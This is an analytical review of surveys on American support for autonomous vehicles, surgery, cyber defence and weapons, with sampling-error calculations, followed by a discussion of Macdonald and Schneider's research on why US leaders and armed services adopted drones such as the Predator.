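In *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* (2022), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues examined whether the pandemic had made Americans more supportive of machines that reduce human contact. The four researchers put their questions in a national election survey in the autumns of 2018 and 2020. Each time, a representative sample of 1,000 adults rated four autonomous technologies from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive). For the most part, support did not rise. The table gives the percentage who were somewhat or very supportive, with a 95 per cent margin of error for each change.

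| Autonomous technology | 2018 | 2020 | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 47.7 | 49.9 | +2.2 | ±4.4 |
| Surgery | 45.3 | 38.1 | −7.2 | ±4.3 |
| Cyber defence | 57.6 | 47.3 | −10.3 | ±4.4 |
| Weapons | 40.7 | 31.0 | −9.7 | ±4.2 |

If a share *p* of *n* people support something, the sampling variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the difference between two separate samples, the variances add up. The standard error of the change for weapons is √(0.407 × 0.593/1,000 + 0.310 × 0.690/1,000), or about 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95 per cent margin of 4.2 points. The observed fall of 9.7 points is more than twice that margin, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the true fall was probably between 5.5 and 13.9 points. For vehicles, the margin is twice the observed change, so support could have fallen by two points or risen by more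 than six.

This formula assumes simple random samples, and online surveys that weight respondents to resemble the population usually have larger errors. Even if weighting doubled the variance, the margin for weapons would grow only to about 5.9 points, and the fall would still be clear. Horowitz and colleagues also give the cyber defence figures as 59 and 48 per cent in one passage, which makes little difference.

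The reason support fell is much less clear. The researchers surveyed different people in the two years, so they could not see whether anyone changed their mind. The 2020 sample was slightly more Democratic, and Democrats were less supportive of autonomous weapons, which may account for a little of the fall. Surveying the same people twice would have solved that problem, but it would not have isolated the effect of the pandemic, which hit the whole country while much else was happening. With only two surveys, the researchers also could not tell whether support was already falling before 2020. Horowitz and colleagues argued that the public had seen no striking change in the technology between the surveys, which removes one rival explanation but not the others.

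The strongest sign that the pandemic affected opinion concerned autonomous surgery. In 2020, people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 rated it 2.51 on average, compared with 2.35 among everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for education, income, party and experience with AI. They suggested that these respondents wanted to protect health workers or themselves. But the average for the whole 2018 sample was 2.48, almost the same as for those who had lost someone. Their loss may have kept their support from falling, or they may always have been more favourable than others.

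### Familiarity and delegation

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) used the same two surveys to examine who supports autonomous technologies. Minerva helped to fund the paper. The researchers expected people who knew and used AI to be more favourable, and built an index of familiarity from 0 to 5 for the 2020 survey. Respondents scored points for using AI at home or at work, for saying they relied on algorithms to choose films or music, and for answering two questions about AI correctly. About 65 per cent scored 0 or 1, and only three people scored 5.

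Moving from low to high familiarity increased support by 9 per cent for autonomous vehicles, 10 per cent for surgery and 6 per cent for cyber defence. Experience explained the increase much better than knowledge did. Answers to the two factual questions were not significantly related to support for any of the technologies, perhaps because the questions were too hard.

The full index had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons, as Horowitz and colleagues had expected. They reasoned that Americans know these weapons from films and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but hardly anyone has used one, so experience with ordinary AI gives people little reason to trust it with killing. Respondents were also more worried about the danger of these weapons to civilians than about the safety of any other application. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is mixed, because one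 part of the index, using AI at home or at work, was associated with more support for autonomous weapons in 2020, as was self-reported experience with AI in 2018.

The researchers also suggested that people who already delegate a task to another person may find it easier to delegate it to a machine. Of the 564 respondents who had never used a ride-sharing app before the pandemic, 42 per cent supported autonomous vehicles, compared with between 62 and 67 per cent of those who had. A large difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, familiarity with AI and other factors.

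People who used ride-sharing apps a few times a year were as supportive of autonomous vehicles as people who used them every week. If letting someone else drive builds trust, more frequent use should build more of it. The lack of a difference suggests that ride-sharing may partly identify people who like new technology. Respondents without a driving licence provide a better test, since they always depend on other people to drive. They were somewhat more favourable to autonomous vehicles (2.52, compared with 2.37 for licence holders), but there were only 123 of them and the difference was not significant. Nearly everyone also relies on someone else for surgery, so the same reasoning would predict more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous vehicles, but it was no more popular.

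For vehicles and surgery, people supported the technology in general more than they were willing to use it themselves. For weapons, support was higher when the question was about a specific use. In 2020, average support was 2.03 for the weapons in general and 2.31 for using them in a mission of high importance to national security. Horowitz and colleagues suggested that people may set ethical concerns aside when the need is severe. The higher figure is still below 2.5, the midpoint of the scale, so the average respondent remained opposed. The effect may also have little to do with autonomy, because in 2015 a more valuable objective had increased support for strikes by both manned and unmanned aircraft.

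### Surveys of 2025 and 2026

The respondents gave all these answers before ChatGPT existed and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made drones a daily news story. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported in September that 39 per cent of Americans in a Gallup survey supported developing autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. This does not show that support has recovered from the 31 per cent of 2020, because the earlier survey asked about adopting the weapons, not developing them.

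Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that support in the Gallup survey rose to 53 per cent if other countries developed such weapons first. In a 2018 Brookings survey that Horowitz and colleagues cite, support rose from 30 to 45 per cent on a similar question. The prospect of a rival's weapons raised support by about 15 points in both surveys, which were seven years apart.

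Americans agree far more about who should make the final decision. In February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's systems, the polling company Morning Consult questioned 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 per cent said a human should always decide before any use of lethal force, and about half supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment. In a poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75 per cent wanted meaningful human judgement in such decisions, according to Rocco, in *New Poll*.

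In the fifth week of the 2026 war with Iran, Fox News found even more agreement among voters, 93 per cent of whom wanted a human to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people. Nearly two thirds were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Republicans were more comfortable (52 per cent) than Democrats (27 per cent), a divide that Macdonald and her colleagues had also found in 2018 and 2020.

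In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) compared autonomous weapons with other military uses of AI. In January 2026 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, and asked them to rate how appropriate six uses were on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents in every country gave the lowest average rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. That average was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

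People who expected AI to benefit society were much more favourable to all six uses, including the autonomous system. People who morally objected to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the autonomous system, but this objection was almost unrelated to views of the six uses taken together. In 2020, scores on the familiarity index had no clear relationship with support for weapons. That is compatible with the finding about expected benefits, since a person can use AI every day without expecting much good from it.

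Opposition to autonomous weapons may also depend on what people expect the weapons to do. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found that moral conviction was common among Americans, but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all the protection of civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Danger to civilians was also the only risk that turned Schneider and Macdonald's respondents away from drones in 2015.

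## Why leaders and armed services choose unmanned weapons

Presidents decide which weapons to use and the armed services largely decide which to buy, though soldiers and citizens may have their own preferences. Macdonald and Schneider studied presidents through their speeches and the services through interviews and documents.

### Presidents and risk

Flying a drone doesn't endanger its pilot, so a cautious president might use drones more than a bold one. Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, tested this idea on George W. Bush and Barack Obama. They used operational code analysis, a method of inferring leaders' beliefs from their public statements. Its verbs-in-context system analyzes the verbs in those statements.

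A coder, or a computer program, picks out each verb and notes who is acting. For the risk measure, only actions by the leader or the leader's own side count. The coder then puts each verb into one of six categories. Three are cooperative (support, promise, reward) and three hostile (oppose, threaten, punish). "We will strike the camps" is a threat, "we struck the camps" is a punishment, and "we stand with the Afghan people" is support. In the standard version of the method, the risk score depends on how evenly the verbs spread across the categories:

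R = 1 − (1 − Σpᵢ²) / (1 − 1/6)

Here pᵢ is the share of verbs in category i. A leader who uses all six categories equally scores 0, and one who uses a single category scores 1. If half the verbs express support, 30 per cent are promises and 20 per cent are punishments, the squared shares add up to 0.38 and the score is about 0.26. The reasoning is that a leader who mixes tactics is hedging, while one who relies on a single tactic is risking everything on it.

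The score measures how varied a leader's words are, not how dangerous the actions would be. A president who only offered support would score 1, as would one who only threatened. Speechwriters also choose many of the verbs with an audience in mind. Researchers can use the method to compare leaders without interviewing them, but it measures how leaders feel about risk only indirectly.

Macdonald and Schneider studied the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013 and found that Bush's calculations about the risks of manned and unmanned weapons changed with the situation, while Obama's stayed constant. In early 2017, they put the result more simply in *How Will Trump Wage War?*, writing that Obama was averse to risk and relied heavily on drones, while Bush accepted more risk and was readier to send manned aircraft. They noted that unmanned strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan had risen from around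 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

Comparing two presidents is a weak test, especially when they had different technology. Bush took office before the United States had fired a missile from a Predator in combat, and Obama inherited a working fleet. Macdonald and Schneider acknowledged that better and more plentiful drones explained some of the increase. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department, said in a report carried by the radio station WMRA that another reason was that detaining suspects had become politically and legally costly. Comparing decisions within one presidency avoids some of these problems, but the fleet was growing throughout. A constant attitude also cannot explain why Obama's use of drones changed from year to year.

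The two scholars' later work raises another difficulty. In the Hoover Institution's *War Against Terror, the Predator Age*, an episode of the podcast accompanying their book, Macdonald says it became clear in Afghanistan and Iraq that manned aircraft faced no significant threat. Protecting pilots therefore became a less important reason to use drones. Leon Panetta, who directed the CIA under Obama, adds that Bush turned to drones in Pakistan because the country objected to American fighter planes and ground troops. Those objections would have given both a bold president and a cautious one reason to use drones there.

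Macdonald and Schneider thought Donald Trump looked more willing than Obama to take risks. Within days of taking office, he approved a raid in Yemen in which a Navy SEAL died and asked the Pentagon for options without Obama's limits on troop numbers and civilian casualties. They expected him to keep using drones but to add more manned strikes and perhaps ground troops. They said it was too early to analyse his speeches.

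The Council on Foreign Relations counted at least 36 drone strikes or raids in Trump's first 45 days, or one every 1.25 days, against one every 5.4 days under Obama. Most of the 36 took place over two days in Yemen, and Macdonald and Schneider noted that manned aircraft also took part in that week's attacks there. Even so, the count shows that the number of drone strikes is a poor guide to a president's caution. If cautious and bold presidents both use many drones, the theory can only be about the proportion of drones to other kinds of force, and a test would have to measure that proportion.

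### The puzzle of the American arsenal

Macdonald said at the Hoover Institution launch of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* that the project began with leaders' tolerance of risk and people's trust in drones. She and Schneider then broadened it to ask why the United States had spent so much on expensive remotely piloted aircraft when it could have concentrated on mines, torpedoes or conventional missiles. They also asked why the Air Force, a service of pilots, had led the way.

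Oxford University Press published Schneider and Macdonald's book on this question in 2025. New Books Network's *The Rise of Unmanned Warfare* lists the book under an earlier title and dates it 2023. Schneider and Macdonald interviewed senior decision-makers, including the former defence secretary Bill Perry, and read military doctrine and historical sources covering more than a century. They used process tracing, which looks within a case for evidence of each step between a proposed cause and its result.

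In the podcast's first episode, also from the Hoover Institution, they consider two simpler answers. One is that armed forces buy unmanned weapons as the technology improves. Macdonald accepts that nobody could have built a Predator without radio and computers, but says better technology doesn't explain why the United States chose remotely piloted aircraft over long-range missiles, or why it did so little to improve its mines. The other is that more money produces more unmanned weapons. Schneider replies that people first have to decide what to spend the money on.

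Macdonald and Schneider's explanation starts with beliefs about what future wars will be like and what technology can do in them. Advocates, whom political scientists call policy entrepreneurs, spread a belief and link it to particular weapons. A war or political crisis then gives them an opening, much as outside events did for the rival scientists in Macdonald's study of the nuclear test ban. But the services control most of the buying, and they favour weapons that suit their identity. Schneider called service identity the main reason the United States buys some technologies and not others. Without a war or a powerful new idea, she expects each service to return to what it already values.

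Macdonald considers the Navy's identity the strongest and the hardest to change. She cites its failed attempt to develop an armed drone for aircraft carriers. According to the Hoover Institution's *The Future Hands Shaping the US's Unmanned Arsenal*, the Navy cancelled its X-47 programme in 2016 after spending $1.4 billion. Michael Horowitz, who moderated the launch, said the idea survived only as a robotic tanker that refuels other aircraft. Macdonald added that an unfamiliar weapon usually needs a champion inside the service, and the carrier drone had none.

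### Military revolutions and casualty aversion

Schneider and Macdonald think two beliefs did most to challenge service identity over the past 30 years. One is the belief in military revolutions, which holds that a new technology sometimes changes war so much that countries quick to adopt it leap ahead of the rest. Soviet strategists wrote about such a change in the 1970s, when they saw American precision weapons and sensors. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from the Nixon administration to Obama's, read their work and brought the idea into American defense thinking.

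Marshall had a small staff and no authority to buy weapons. In the Hoover Institution's *American Primacy and the Information Revolution*, Schneider describes how Marshall built influence through other people. He paid for historians and think tanks, ran war games, and in 1986 organised a working group of promising thinkers who later rose to senior posts. In 1989 he gave the strategist Andrew Krepinevich a year to find out whether the Soviets were right. Krepinevich also had to work out how America should compete if they were, how to encourage them to waste money if they were not, and how to prepare in case the Americans had judged this wrongly.

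The 1991 Gulf War seemed to prove the Soviets right, because American forces quickly defeated a large army and lost only about 150 people. But Marshall remained cautious. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* quotes his admission in 1999, after almost twenty years of study, that he had no framework for analysing the effects of information warfare.

Casualty aversion came from the Vietnam War. Macdonald explained at the launch that officers and politicians blamed the loss of public support on the deaths Americans saw on television, and concluded that they would need to avoid such deaths to win future wars. The Air Force was still teaching this in 2005, when Schneider was a young officer there. By then, researchers had found that Americans tolerate casualties better when they believe in a war and expect to win it.

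A general who believes voters will not accept deaths has a reason to buy unmanned weapons, even if that belief is wrong. In the 2015 survey, danger to the aircrew did more than any other risk to make Americans choose drones. This may seem to support the general's belief, but it does not prove it. Macdonald thinks the belief lasted because officers had learned it in combat. Marshall's idea was more academic and had to be taught, so people held it less firmly.

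### How the Air Force came to buy the Predator

The Predator began as a small project. General Atomics, an American company that had seen Israel use drones, spent heavily on it before the Pentagon showed much demand. The aircraft flew reconnaissance over Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s. During those years militants in Somalia shot down an American helicopter and killed 18 soldiers, and Captain Scott O'Grady had to hide for six days after losing his fighter over Bosnia. Both events strengthened the case for sending machines. (The book puts O'Grady in the wrong aircraft, an F-117, as the reviewer Carl Rhodes points out. It was an F-16.)

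The Air Force had shown little interest in drones until the Army looked likely to take control of them. In 1996 its chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, claimed the Predator for the Air Force and warned his generals that the Army and Marines might otherwise decide how such aircraft developed. Service identity helped the drone in this case because pilots who had little enthusiasm for it were even more reluctant to let another service have it.

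James Roche, a member of Marshall's 1986 group, became Secretary of the Air Force in 2001. He recalled that tests with the Army's Hellfire missile exposed two problems. The missile climbed after launch because the Army had designed it for low-flying helicopters, and people inside a building often survived when it exploded. Army engineers changed the software and added a sleeve that broke into fragments. Pilots were harder to convince. They told Roche that a manned aircraft could do anything an armed drone could, and do it better.

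That resistance weakened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Predator could watch a target for hours and then strike it, and Congress had greatly increased military spending. Robert Gates, who became defence secretary in 2006, pressed the Air Force for more drones until, as one retired general recalled, it kept 65 patrols in the air at once. Gates also dismissed the Air Force chief, Michael Moseley, and replaced him with Norton Schwartz, who strongly supported drones. Gates's public reason for the dismissal was the Air Force's poor control of nuclear weapons, so the dispute over drones, which the podcast presents as the reason, may have been only part of the cause.

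Marshall's followers had wanted networks of autonomous weapons that could strike a powerful enemy from far away. Instead, they helped to create the Predator and Reaper, which needed remote crews and could not survive strong air defences. When Macdonald reread the book before its launch, she was struck by how close Marshall had twice come to success, first after the Gulf War and again just before September 2001.

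### What the reviewers questioned

Rhodes, reviewing the book for the Australian Army Research Centre, wanted more about operational demand. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could watch a place for longer than manned aircraft could. That endurance explains much of its adoption, and the podcast discusses it at length. Demand for Predators is also consistent with the air controllers' preference for manned aircraft in a firefight, because commanders mainly wanted them for surveillance.

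Demand can explain some of the neglect that Schneider and Macdonald attribute to beliefs and identity. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told the podcast that the American military stopped buying anti-ship weapons because its Navy had no serious rival in the 1990s and 2000s. Identity better explains why Gates had to force the Air Force to supply what troops needed. It also better explains why the service later worked on automated dogfighting, although Schneider, who served in a fighter squadron, says pilots now do almost all their fighting from beyond the horizon.

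Wes Hutto, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, found it unclear whether advocates or events determine which weapons are chosen. Schneider and Macdonald emphasise the advocates, but advocates often seem to succeed only when a war happens to suit their weapon. The Predator's history supports Hutto's criticism, since Schneider herself said that General Atomics would probably have failed without the September 2001 attacks. Fogleman and Roche still mattered, because their work meant that an armed drone was nearly ready when the attacks created demand for one.

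A theory in which both matter is hard to refute unless it specifies what happens when one is missing. The book's cases help a little. Marshall had advocates throughout the Pentagon, but a war that did not suit his plans still diverted them. Underwater drones may be an opposite case, since Schneider thinks the Navy would have done more with them if submariners had had a forceful champion. But historians can identify a champion more easily after a weapon has succeeded, so Schneider and Macdonald would need to look equally hard for energetic advocates whose weapons failed.

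Robert Coventry's main objection was that the book contains almost nothing about the CIA, which helped to pioneer the Predator. The omission matters because the CIA had no corps of fighter pilots to protect. If it accepted armed drones much more readily than the Air Force did, that would be strong evidence that service identity explains the Air Force's hesitation. If it was just as hesitant, the cause was probably something else, such as cost, law or immature technology. In the podcast, Panetta describes how the agency used drones in Pakistan but does not make that comparison.

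### An arsenal for the wrong wars

Schneider and Macdonald warn that the resulting arsenal suits neither a war like Ukraine's nor a conflict with China. In Ukraine, both armies lose and replace thousands of small, cheap drones. The Reaper is too expensive to lose in such numbers and too vulnerable to fly near good air defences. Against China, Pettyjohn said, the United States would need longer-range missiles, weapons that can sink ships or damage whole airfields, and many more air defences.

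These are different problems, and copying Ukraine would not solve both. Schneider pointed out at the launch that quadcopters built for a land war may be of little use in a mainly naval conflict across the Pacific. In both wars, though, fighting for a long time is expensive. She and Macdonald argue that American planners bought weapons that made war politically easier, by keeping Americans out of danger, and gave too little attention to the financial cost. Macdonald said she hoped the military would learn from Ukraine to invest in munitions again.

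The criticism benefits from hindsight, since Predators and Reapers suited the wars the United States was fighting when it bought them. But Schneider and Macdonald had doubts before the invasion of Ukraine. Schneider recalled writing a memo in about 2017 that urged the military not to buy only expensive systems. Macdonald said "The world caught up with us," as this opinion had become common by the time the book appeared.

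American purchases in 2025 partly followed the pattern Macdonald and Schneider describe. The Air Force's main new drone programme was the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will fly alongside manned fighters and carry extra weapons for them. The Navy budgeted more than $300 million for unmanned vessels in the 2025 fiscal year but still wanted a much larger manned fleet. The Marines, whom Schneider expected to adopt cheap drones most readily, set up an attack drone team in March 2025.

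Other obstacles had less to do with identity. The Replicator programme, begun under President Biden, aimed to field several thousand expendable autonomous systems by August 2025. Horowitz, who worked on it at the Pentagon, said that moving 0.05 per cent of the defence budget took more than 40 briefings to congressional committees. When the Army tried to buy a small reconnaissance drone, added requirements raised the price from a target of $1,000 to $17,000, according to Michael Brown, who had led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

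In December 2025 the Pentagon launched the Drone Dominance Program, a plan to spend about $1 billion on hundreds of thousands of small attack drones, with the first orders due in early 2026. The program is a much larger move towards cheap drones than the services had made themselves, and it came from the Pentagon's leaders, as Gates's push for Predators did. Air Force spending on Predators and Reapers stagnated once attention moved to China. If Schneider and Macdonald are right about service identity, spending on the small drones may also stagnate when the services have to pay for them with money they would rather spend on ships, fighters and armoured vehicles.
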